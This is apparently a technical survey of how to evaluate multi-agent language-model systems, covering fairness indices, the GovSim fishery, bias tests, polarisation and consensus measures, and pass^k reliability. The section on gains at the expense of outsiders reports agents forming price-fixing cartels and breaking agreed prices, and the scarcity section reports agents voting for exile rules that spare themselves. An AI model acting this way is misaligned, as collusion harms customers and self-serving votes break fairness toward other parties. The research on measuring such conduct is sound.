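Nash welfare is the product of all the payoffs, so it rises with both the total payoff and equality, and it is 0 if any agent gets nothing. The worst-off agent's share is the smallest payoff divided by T.

| Payoffs | Gini | Jain | Nash welfare | Worst-off agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10, 10) | 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 25% |
| (25, 5, 5, 5) | 0.375 | 0.57 | 3,125 | 12.5% |
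| (15, 15, 5, 5) | 0.25 | 0.80 | 5,625 | 12.5% |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 0 | 1 | 625 | 25% |

With (25, 5, 5, 5), the first agent differs from each of the other three by 20. Each difference counts twice, which gives a total of 120, so the Gini coefficient is 120/(2 × 4 × 40) = 0.375. Jain's index is 40²/(4 × 700), or about 0.57.

The worst-off agent's share cannot distinguish (25, 5, 5, 5) from (15, 15, 5, 5). More seriously, the Gini coefficient and Jain's index both give (5, 5, 5, 5) a perfect score, although one agent is much worse off than under (25, 5, 5, 5) and nobody is better off. Of the four measures, only Nash welfare ranks (25, 5, 5, 5) above (5, 5, 5, 5).

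These indices also need a quantity with a true zero, such as money or fish. Adding 10 to every payoff in (25, 5, 5, 5) halves the Gini coefficient to 0.1875, even though the gaps between the agents stay the same.

Equal shares are not always fair. Suppose the first of four agents did 25 of the 40 hours of work and the others did 5 each. Payoffs of (25, 5, 5, 5) then give everyone 1 per hour, while equal payoffs of 10 each give the first agent 0.4 per hour and the others 2. An evaluator who applies the Gini coefficient to payoffs per hour gets 0 for the unequal payoffs and 0.19 for the equal ones, but has to justify measuring contribution in hours. Equal shares can also be unfair when needs differ. If four agents shop for households of different sizes, equal food parcels give the largest household the least food per person.

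### GovSim and the shared fishery

GovSim, from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024), is a good template for a social benchmark because it reports several measures of the same episode. In its fishery, five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 per agent, indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

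An episode lasts at most 12 months. Efficiency is the total catch as a share of the 600 tons the group could sustainably catch in that time. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' total catches. Over-use is the share of individual catches that exceed the sustainable limit. The table gives averages over the three scenarios, with five runs of each, for models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Runs lasting 12 months | Months survived | Efficiency | Equality | Over-use |
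|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 55.0% | 94.4% | 10.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 48.8% | 91.4% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 26.2% | 91.4% | 27.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 | 16.7% | 91.0% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 1.0 | 16.7% | 57.3% | 20.0% |

Groups of Claude 3 Haiku agents destroyed the resource in the first month of every run, but they shared what they took almost as equally as Claude 3 Opus's groups did. A group can also sustain the resource but share it unequally. In *Kant-Q* (2026), which uses conventional learning algorithms instead of language models, one group sustained the lake for all 12 months and caught 113 tons per agent, close to the maximum of 120, but its equality score was only 0.70.

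Over-use can mislead because it counts catches regardless of size. Llama 3 8B had about the same over-use as Claude 3 Opus, whose groups survived almost seven months.

Equality is a reasonable standard here because, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out, every agent in GovSim has the same role and the same right to fish. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit to a group of four GPT-4o agents, equality fell from 94.4 to 71.7 percent. The newcomer joined three months late, but that alone would have left equality above 90 percent over a run of six or seven months if the agents fishing each month had caught equal amounts.

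Groups survived four months longer on average when each agent's memory included a one-sentence warning that stocks would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable limit. Many of the agents had apparently failed to work out the consequences of their catches, so a collapse does not prove that the agents were greedy.

### Newer models and scarcity

Newer models manage the lake better, but still not reliably. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version of the fishery where each agent needs 7 tons a round. An agent that cannot cover a shortfall from its savings drops out permanently. When the lake could easily feed everyone, at least one agent was still fishing after 12 rounds in 29 of 40 runs, and no agent dropped out in 21. The average Gini coefficient was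 0.08. These results are not directly comparable with the 2024 results, because the minimum catch changes the game and the earlier averages include the two harder scenarios.

When the agents could also write laws and vote on them, the number of runs without starvation rose from 21 to 30. The increase is significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.211). Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* that elected leaders increased the group's total catch by 55.4 percent and its survival time by 128.6 percent. Neither figure measures how evenly the agents shared the catch.

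Equality is a poor guide when resources are scarce. In Rehm's harshest setting, the lake eventually yields only 28 tons a round for five agents that need 35 in total, or 7 each. An equal split gives each agent 5.6 tons, so all five go short. Giving 7 tons to four agents and nothing to the fifth feeds four of them, but the equal split scores better on all four measures in the first table.

Agents in this setting can pass a law that exiles a member. When they made laws in the ordinary way, only one of 40 runs ended without starvation. Letting them reason at length before deciding raised this to 11, and so did giving the group a reserve of 100 tons. But all 11 successes with longer reasoning involved exiling members, while 10 of the 11 with a reserve kept all five agents. The success measure doesn't distinguish these outcomes, because it counts starvation but not exile. The Gini coefficient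 gives some indication of the difference, at 0.17 with longer reasoning and 0.09 with the reserve.

Agents can also word a law impartially but vote on it according to whom it affects. Agents wrote general rules for removal, and a preview then showed whom each rule would remove. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposal 85 percent of the time when the preview named another agent and 3 percent of the time when it named Qwen itself. Seven of the eight models favoured themselves in this way.

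### MAC-Fairness: does identity change how agents behave?

Developers usually test models for bias by asking them questions. In BBQ, a common test, a question might describe a young person and an old person and ask which is forgetful. If the text doesn't say, the unbiased answer is that nobody can tell. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, argue that such scores depend too much on irrelevant details. They gave 13 models the same questions in 22 formats, which differed in how they listed the possible answers and whether the model had to explain its answer before or after giving it.

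In the median case, the format accounted for 55 to 90 percent of the variation in a model's score, depending on the measure. With five runs in each of 22 formats, the format would appear to account for about 19 percent even if it had no effect. The most striking example, which the paper presents as a 57-fold change and a reversal of direction, is also weaker than it looks. GLM 4.7 Flash's score for bias about physical appearance ranged from 0.122 to −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the ratio is huge because −0.002 is practically zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for age bias on ambiguous questions is better evidence, at 0.19 in one format and 0.39 in another.

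Their alternative, MAC-Fairness, uses the questions to start conversations between two agents running on the same model. One agent receives an identity, such as "You are a Black physician", and the other receives none. Both answer alone, then see the previous round's answers and answer again. The shift rate is the probability that an agent adopts its partner's previous answer, given that the two disagreed:

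λ = P(own answer now = partner's previous answer | the previous answers differed)

Suppose an agent gives way in 30 of 100 disagreements when its prompt describes it as White and in 24 of 100 when the prompt describes it as Black, with everything else the same. The difference of 6 percentage points measures the effect of the assigned identity. To measure how an agent treats its partner, Tang and colleagues compare how often the agent gives way with and without knowing the partner's identity, then compare this change between identities.

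The study covered 8 million conversations with eight open-weight models, using questions from three bias tests. In 10 of the 48 combinations of model and identity, agents told they had that identity gave way to their partner significantly less often on all three sets of questions. No combination showed a consistent effect in the other direction. Most of the 10 cases involved agents described as Black or older, and most came from the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 models. Only GLM 4.7 Flash consistently treated its partner differently by race or gender, giving way more readily to a partner identified as Black than to one identified as White, and to a woman than to a man.

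The two methods measure different behaviour, so they can give different results without either being wrong. A model might answer every BBQ question correctly but give way less often when told that it is an older physician. Another might rely on stereotypes in its answers but give way equally often to everyone.

There is less evidence that the conversation method is more reliable. The conversations all used a single format, and any effect of that format cancels out only if it is the same for every identity. With so many conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the differences matters more than how many are significant. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest models tested, took only the question tests, so the study doesn't show how they behave in conversation.

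### Gains at the expense of outsiders

An index that covers only the agents can improve when they harm everyone else. Suppose two sellers and two buyers each gain 10 from trade in a competitive market. The sellers then raise their prices, so that each seller gains 14 and each buyer only 4. Among the sellers alone, the Gini coefficient stays at 0 and Nash welfare rises from 100 to 196. Among all four, the Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.28 and Nash welfare falls from 10,000 to 3,136.

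Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, measured how far agents raise prices in repeated competition. They prompted the agents, which ran mainly on DeepSeek-R1, to maximise profit, without suggesting that they collude. Patient agents had to consider profit over a long period, while short-sighted agents did not. The competitive price is the one at which no seller could gain by changing its own price alone.

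| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |

Collusion weakened when agents differed in patience or data, but not when they differed in model size, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. A test with two copies of the same agent could therefore overstate the risk of collusion in some markets but not in others. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found that warning agents against collusion lowered prices without making them fully competitive. Adding a new competitor had the strongest effect.

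Some recent models still collude. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulated businesses and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large would occur about 10 percent of the time. Counting cartels also doesn't measure how much customers lose. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes another simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

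*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) offers a more general way to detect gains at others' expense, which is to classify each action by its effect on the agent and on the whole group. In its simulation, 225 agents choose among nine neighbourhoods, each with room for 50, and a resident's score is highest when the neighbourhood is half full. Under the paper's formula, an agent that moves from a neighbourhood of 20 to one of 29 gains 0.1 points, but the other residents of the two neighbourhoods lose a total of 1.34. Everyone affected in this study is an agent in the simulation, but an evaluator could also include effects on outsiders in the group total.

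Agents that buy on behalf of people can be unfair to sellers without colluding. In Bansal, Hua and colleagues' *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, ask questions and choose an offer. They accepted the first offer 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest seller, but in its mildest case the first offer won 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a 4.5-fold advantage. If the order of replies were random, every seller would win equally often in the long run, so a Gini coefficient of total sales would not reveal this bias. Evaluators have to compare sales with the order of replies to detect it.

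Customers can also end up worse off. Bansal and colleagues measure consumer welfare as the value of what customers wanted and received, minus what they paid. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

A survey alone can miss unfair outcomes, because people may not notice that their agent is doing badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings for 69 employees. In certain runs, some employees had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. But participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint.

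### What ChatArena, AgentVerse and Sotopia can measure

None of the three environments reports a fairness index, but an evaluator could calculate some from their records.

| Question | ChatArena | AgentVerse | Sotopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agents gain equally? | If the game gives comparable rewards | Only in simulations with individual payoffs | Roughly, from the judge's scores |
| Did identity change treatment? | With matched episodes | With matched episodes | With matched episodes |
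| Did outsiders lose? | Not unless the user adds them | Not as a score | Partly, from the social-rules score |

ChatArena can record a reward for each player, so a user could build GovSim's fishery in it and calculate all of GovSim's measures. In a game like chess, an equality index would show only that one player won. For a classroom discussion, an evaluator could calculate from the saved messages how equally the students spoke, but not how much each learned.

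AgentVerse's task-solving system produces one answer for the whole group, so there are no individual gains to compare. Its prisoner's dilemma has a payoff for each player, which an evaluator could work out from the players' choices. In Minecraft, the record shows agents destroying a village library, but no score measures the villagers' loss.

Sotopia's goal scores are a poor basis for the indices because a point may be worth more to one agent than to the other. Its scores for material benefits can also be negative. If one agent scores 1 and the other −1, the total is 0 and the Gini coefficient is undefined. The price of the chair would be better evidence, but calculating each agent's share of the gains would also require the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. The task gives only their targets.

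To test for unequal treatment in any of the three environments, an evaluator would need to run the same episode several times, changing only one character's race, age or gender. Comparing the scores of Sotopia's older and younger characters would mix the effect of age with those of occupation, personality and goal. Sotopia's LLM judge might also rate the same behaviour differently depending on the character, so the evaluator should compare prices or other outcomes that need no judge.

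Sotopia's social-rules score could penalise two sellers who agree to overcharge their customers. But the sellers could still get full marks for achieving their goals, and the penalty would not depend on how many customers paid the higher price or how much they lost.

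## Measuring polarisation and consensus

Polarisation can mean that opinions are far apart, that agents interact only with others who agree with them, or that opposing sides dislike each other. These can change independently, so an evaluator needs a separate measure for each.

### Spread, camps and extremes

The simplest measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean opinion. It does not show whether the group has split into camps. Suppose eight agents rate a proposal from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). In one group, four agents are at −1 and four at 1. In another, six are at 0, one is at −2 and one at 2. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

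| Eight opinions | Variance | Share at the extremes | Average distance from neutral | Fragmentation | Bimodality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps: four at −1, four at 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two outliers: −2, six at 0, 2 | 1 | 25% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| All eight at 2 | 0 | 100% | 2 | 0 | undefined |

The share at the extremes is higher for the group with two outliers, although most of its members are neutral. The fragmentation index, from Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents*, compares the share of supporters, s, with the share of opponents, o:

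F = 1 − |s − o| / (s + o)

It ignores neutral agents, so one supporter and one opponent among eight are enough for the maximum of 1. Sarle's bimodality coefficient does separate the two groups:

b = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It is 1 for the two camps and 4 for the group with outliers. Both distributions are symmetrical, so their skewness is 0.

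The last row of the table shows that a group can agree completely on an extreme position. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found a milder version of this in simulated societies of 100 agents. When prompts made the agents more agreeable, their positions moved closer together (the variance fell from 1.26 to 0.80 on a scale from −3 to 3) but further from neutral (the average distance rose from 1.30 to 1.51).

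### Neighbours, ties and warmth

None of these measures depends on who talks to whom. Suppose the two camps of four sit in a ring, where each agent hears only its two neighbours. Each camp can sit together, or members of the two camps can alternate around the ring.

| Measure | Side by side | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between neighbours | 0.5 | 2 |
| Correlation with neighbours' average opinion | 0.71 | −1 |
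| E-I index | −0.5 | 1 |

The E-I index compares the number of external ties, E, which link agents from different groups, with the number of internal ties, I:

E-I = (E − I) / (E + I)

The index runs from −1, when every tie is within a group, to 1, when every tie is between groups. With the camps side by side, two of the eight ties are between groups and six are within them, so the index is (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5.

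The index also depends on the sizes of the camps. If seven agents support a proposal, one opposes it and every agent is connected to every other, 7 of the 28 ties cross between camps. This also gives −0.5, even though no agents have avoided each other. A similar imbalance may explain much of one of Bin Tareaf's results, in which the index fell from −0.36 to −0.67 in societies whose members had very similar personalities. The fall looks like segregation, but the opinions of connected agents were almost uncorrelated in every condition, so one camp may simply have become much larger than the other.

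The gap in warmth measures dislike of the other side. Each agent rates both sides from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the gap is its rating of its own side minus its rating of the other. An agent that gives its own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50, whatever it thinks about policy.

### How to find out what an agent thinks

Bin Tareaf asks each agent privately for its position every five rounds, over 30 rounds. Asking privately separates an agent's position from what it posts. But the original question reminded agents of their previous answer and of the average of the posts they had seen, which could influence their answers. Without these reminders, 29 of 36 effects kept the same direction, but opinions were more extreme, so the reminders had been shifting answers towards the average.

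*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) surveys agents after every round. The agents rate six statements from 1 to 7, and the software converts the ratings to a single score between −1 and 1. Three statements favour the policy and three oppose it, so with equal weights an agent that agrees with everything scores 0.

Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, use a separate program to score what the agents write on a scale from −1 to 1. They do not ask the agents to rate themselves, because language models tend to choose the middle of a scale or a round value. On 120 test texts, the program's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the target scores. However, an agent that writes diplomatically may look more moderate than it would in a private survey.

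Surveying agents repeatedly can also change their answers. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues therefore ran a control in which agents took the surveys and remembered their answers but never discussed the issue. The standard deviation of opinions started at 0.47. After 20 rounds, it had risen to 0.60 with GPT-4.1 and fallen to 0.14 with Claude Opus 5. Without this control, a researcher might have attributed convergence among Opus 5 agents to discussion.

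Studies also connect their agents in different networks, and a result from one network may not hold on another. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues usually connect every agent to every other. Bin Tareaf's agents see a feed of up to ten posts and can follow or unfollow each other. Jiang and colleagues connect each agent to the five agents whose current opinions are closest to its original one.

Adding agents to a run is no substitute for more runs, because agents in the same run influence each other. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) notes that observations within one unit are not independent replicates. For a measure such as variance, a run with 500 agents gives one observation.

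### Reproducing an echo chamber

A common explanation for echo chambers is that people are recommended like-minded contacts. Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* by rebuilding an earlier simulation by Chenxi Wang and colleagues. EASE separates a simulation into environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation, so researchers can change one part and keep the others fixed. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, and updated their beliefs once per simulated day after reading the opinions of selected neighbours.

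On a scale-free network, in which a few agents have many connections, variance rose by 0.590 in the reproduction, close to the original's 0.584. On a random network, it rose by only 0.460, compared with 0.936 in the original.

Sarangi and colleagues then kept the scale-free network and changed which neighbours each agent heard from. The table gives averages over five runs. The starting values follow from the final values and the reported changes.

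| Measure | Start | Similar contacts | Random contacts | Opposing contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation (variance) | 2.13 | 2.722 | 2.431 | 1.796 |
| Disagreement between neighbours | 2.59 | 2.228 | – | 1.557 |
| Correlation with neighbours | −0.20 | 0.382 | 0.447 | 0.412 |

Opposing contacts reduced polarisation below its starting value, while similar contacts increased it. The difference of 0.93 is large compared with the margin of 0.15 the paper reports for a related condition. But the correlation with neighbours rose by about the same amount whether agents heard from opposing or similar contacts. Opposing contacts therefore brought the population closer together without making neighbours less alike relative to everyone else.

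A fall in disagreement between neighbours suggests an echo chamber only if the variance of opinions across the population has not fallen too. Sarangi and colleagues treat less disagreement between neighbours as one sign of an echo chamber, but in their study it fell most with opposing contacts, where opinions across the whole population moved closer together.

The result also depends on the agents' design and underlying model. In a version where agents could post, reply and like, final polarisation was 2.990. It fell to 2.695 when agents no longer saw a record of their own past decisions, and to 2.391 when they also had a simpler memory. With Qwen3.5-4B in place of GPT-4o mini, the final correlation between agents' opinions and their neighbours' was −0.110, so like-minded neighbourhoods did not appear.

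### Polarisation written into the persona

Agents can also be polarised before they interact. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built personas from real respondents' answers to a US election survey. A persona might include "You are a strong Democrat", a vote for Joe Biden, and lists of people and groups the agent loves or hates. In each run, 500 agents used a simulated version of Twitter for 5,000 steps, reposting messages and deciding whether to follow their authors. The researchers ran each condition ten times. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, but a smaller test with GPT-5.4 mini gave similar results.

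With the full personas, almost no agent followed anyone from the other party, even though half of each feed favoured posts from that party. When the researchers removed the lists of loves and hates, the party label and the past vote, ties across parties became much more common, approaching the 21.5 percent found in a real network of US legislators. The agents still had a political ideology and a list of issues they cared about.

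If 21.5 percent of ties cross between parties, the E-I index is 0.215 − 0.785 = −0.57. Most ties are therefore still within a party, so the paper overstates the change when it describes it as a move towards almost full integration.

Removing the same statements only from the public biographies, which other agents see, had little effect. The segregation therefore came mainly from the instructions each agent received about itself, not from how it appeared to others. Showing that the platform divided its users would require a test that changes the platform and keeps the personas fixed.

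Different statements also affected different measures. In a questionnaire before the simulation, the gap in warmth was about 15 points larger for the full personas than for the people they were based on. Removing the loves and hates closed this difference, but whom the agents said they would follow changed only after the party label was removed too. No version of the personas matched all the human figures, so a researcher who checked only the gap in warmth could have accepted personas that still produced an almost completely segregated network.

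### One protocol, six models

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues instead compared six models, using the same personas and survey for each. Ten agents discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. The standard deviation of their opinions started at 0.47, and the table shows its final values. The last two columns come from a separate test with five strong supporters and five strong opponents.

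| Model | With discussion | Without discussion | Committed agents, with discussion | Committed agents still on their side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | – | – |

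In the test with committed agents, the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents stayed in two camps, while most of the division among the Opus 5 agents disappeared. Without discussion, every committed agent stayed on its own side. With discussion, 20 percent of the Opus 5 agents crossed to the other side, which suggests that another 20 percent ended exactly at neutral.

A researcher who used only one of these models could therefore conclude that discussion produces consensus or that it leaves people divided, depending on the model. The models ranked similarly on another issue, a four-day working week (rank correlation 0.83), so the differences are not specific to electric vehicles. But each condition had only three to five runs, and both issues concern economic policy.

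The study also provides better evidence about whether divisions last than about how they begin, because none of the populations polarised when all the agents started neutral.

### Drift towards agreement

Most debates between agents seem to reduce disagreement. In *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025), pairs of agents debated 362 contested topics without being told to agree. The embeddings of their final positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. This is weak evidence of agreement, because two texts that take opposite sides on the same topic can also have similar embeddings. The agents ran on a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Pairs told to be contrarian converged less, but they ran on a different model.

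Jiang and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they score which side each text supports. They compared 50 agents running on Phi-4, a small language model, with 50 that followed a fixed rule for averaging their original opinion with their neighbours' opinions. On gun control, the variance was 0.261 for the language-model agents and 0.619 for the rule-based ones. On abortion, it was 0.347 and 0.575 respectively.

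Part of this agreement came from agents giving up their own positions. Jiang and colleagues added up each agent's squared distance from its original opinion, weighted by how stubborn the agent was supposed to be. The total was 13.2 times as high for the language-model agents as for the rule-based ones. Low variance can therefore mean that the agents no longer represent the views they were given, which matters if they are meant to represent different groups of people in a discussion.

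### When a correct minority gives way

Suppose the planner and the coder believe the login page is fixed, but the tester has found that it still accepts logins without a password. If the tester gives in, the variance in their opinions falls to 0 and the team reaches full consensus on the wrong answer.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) studied a panel of seven models that judged whether pieces of code were correct. The judges first voted independently, then saw each other's verdicts and reasons and voted again. After one round of debate, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

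Before the debate, at least one judge dissented from about two thirds of the panel's wrong verdicts, and these dissenters were right because only two verdicts were possible. By the third round, every wrong verdict was unanimous. Shu also replaced one judge's vote with the result of running some of the code's tests. This corrected a few verdicts before the debate but none afterwards, because a single vote cannot overturn a large majority.

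The judges did not necessarily persuade each other. When Shu asked them to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts, the increase in unanimity was 79.6 percent of the increase after a full debate. These figures also come from the easier cases, because Shu had to exclude 309 of the 600 pieces of code after at least one judge gave an unreadable answer, and the judges had disagreed more about the excluded pieces.

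*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) used three small open-weight models to compare three-agent debates with agents that reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Debate increased the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. In two of the models, it also improved accuracy by about one percentage point over a vote on the agents' first answers.

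*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents in a correct minority were more likely to keep their answer than agents in an incorrect minority were to correct theirs. But it also found that a wrong majority made agents less likely to correct themselves.

Consensus is a poor signal for ending a debate. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), when the agents agreed before the final round, their accuracy ranged from 67.9 to 94.9 percent. An evaluator should keep the agents' independent first answers and report how often the group is unanimously wrong. On a political question with no agreed answer, the evaluator can report how many agents abandoned their original position.

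### What the three environments lack

ChatArena, AgentVerse and Sotopia do not measure polarisation, and each lacks some of what the measures need.

| Requirement | ChatArena | AgentVerse | Sotopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private questions about opinions | User has to add them | User has to add them | User has to add them |
| Enough agents to form camps | Built-in games suit small groups | Teams of two to four in the main tests | Two agents in the standard version |
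| A network | User can set who receives each message | Depends on the scenario | A single link |
| Time for opinions to change | Until the game ends | Task-solving ends once the group succeeds | At most 20 turns |

ChatArena is the easiest of the three to adapt. For example, a user could arrange agents in a ring and ask each one a private question after every round.

AgentVerse's task-solving system is poorly suited to studying consensus. In its vertical structure, the discussion ends when the reviewers agree, so a high rate of agreement would partly reflect the stopping rule. The classroom simulation avoids this problem but does not record students' opinions.

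Most of the measures are also uninformative with only two agents, as in Sotopia. The E-I index can only be −1 or 1, and the correlation between each agent's opinion and its neighbour's is −1 whenever the two disagree, however slightly. Sotopia's closest measure to warmth is its relationship score, but this rates how two characters get on, not how they feel about two sides. Later versions allow larger groups or 40 consecutive episodes, but an evaluator would still have to add a measure of opinion.

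Researchers studying polarisation would find it easier to start with software designed for social simulation, such as Sarangi and colleagues' SiliSocS. It builds on Concordia, includes simulated social networks and lets researchers question agents between rounds.

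## Stability over time and robustness to faulty or hostile agents

A measure of consensus or polarisation describes one group at one moment. If five agents have agreed on a plan by round 10, an evaluator can still test whether the same set-up would produce the same plan again, whether the agents have stopped changing their positions, whether the agreement would last until round 100, and whether it would survive if one agent began to send false reports. A group can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the naming game, for example, populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet always settled on one letter, but not always the same one.

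### Repeated runs and pass^k

*τ-bench* (2024), the customer-service test that preceded τ²-bench, introduced pass^k, a measure of repeatability. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent tries at a task, averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds in 90 percent of tries at a task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Its pass@8, the chance of at least one success in eight tries, is almost 1. A programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works may care about pass@8, but a company whose agent gets one chance with each of eight customers should care about pass^8.

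If an agent succeeds in c of n tries at a task, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. With nine successes in ten tries, only 9 of the 45 possible sets of eight tries leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 0.20. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power gives 0.43, but this shortcut is too high on average.

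Two agents with the same success rate can have very different pass^k scores. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a success rate of 50 percent and a pass^8 of 50 percent. An agent with a 50 percent chance of solving each task on every attempt has the same success rate, but its pass^8 is 0.4 percent.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9 percent of the tasks at least once, the most of any model, but its pass^20 was only 17.6 percent. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on ordinary success, at 58.3 percent, but second on pass^20, at 46.9 percent. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002 percent, so it must solve nearly half of them almost every time. These pass^20 figures are probably slightly too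 high, because they seem to use the shortcut above, which gives a task with 19 successes in 20 runs a score of 0.36 rather than 0.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the ordinary success rate to get the chance that an agent succeeds twice more after succeeding once. Agents can also fail consistently. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks of one type. The gap between its pass@3 and pass^3 was therefore zero, as it would be for a perfect agent.

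Twenty runs per task is unusually many. *SEATauBench* uses three, and many of the group studies in earlier sections used one to five per condition. SWE-bench allows one attempt at each software issue, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of industrial maintenance work, adopts pass^k but reports k = 1 by default, which is the ordinary success rate. It runs its LLM judge five times on each trace, but this averages out only the judge's inconsistency. A rule that always gives the same verdict avoids that inconsistency, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) favours τ-bench partly because it checks the final state of a database.

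A small number of runs leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a team succeeds in three runs out of three, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is 29 to 100 percent. After 20 successes in 20 runs, it is 83 to 100 percent. Runs of the same task also tend to have similar results, so an evaluator with 507 tasks and 20 runs of each does not have 10,140 independent results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* accounts for this by calculating intervals from resampled tasks, keeping all of each task's outcomes together.

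### Settling, lasting and recovering

To measure time to convergence, an evaluator needs a rule for when a group has settled. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 104 agents discuss topics such as an election. Five of them had instructions never to change their extreme views. After each round, every agent rated six statements from 1 to 7. A run ended when the ratings changed by less than 0.15 points on average between rounds, or after five rounds. The table shows how far the average rating had moved from its starting value towards the extremists' ratings.

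| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.85 | 2.78 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.84 | 2.89 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.89 | 2.86 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.53 | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

After one round, the four populations looked much the same. The Sonnet agents then reversed about two thirds of their shift, although the extremists were still there. Sonnet's average moved by only 0.04 between rounds 2 and 3, so a stopping rule based on this average alone would have ended the run before the next fall. The actual rule counts changes in either direction, which can cancel out in the average.

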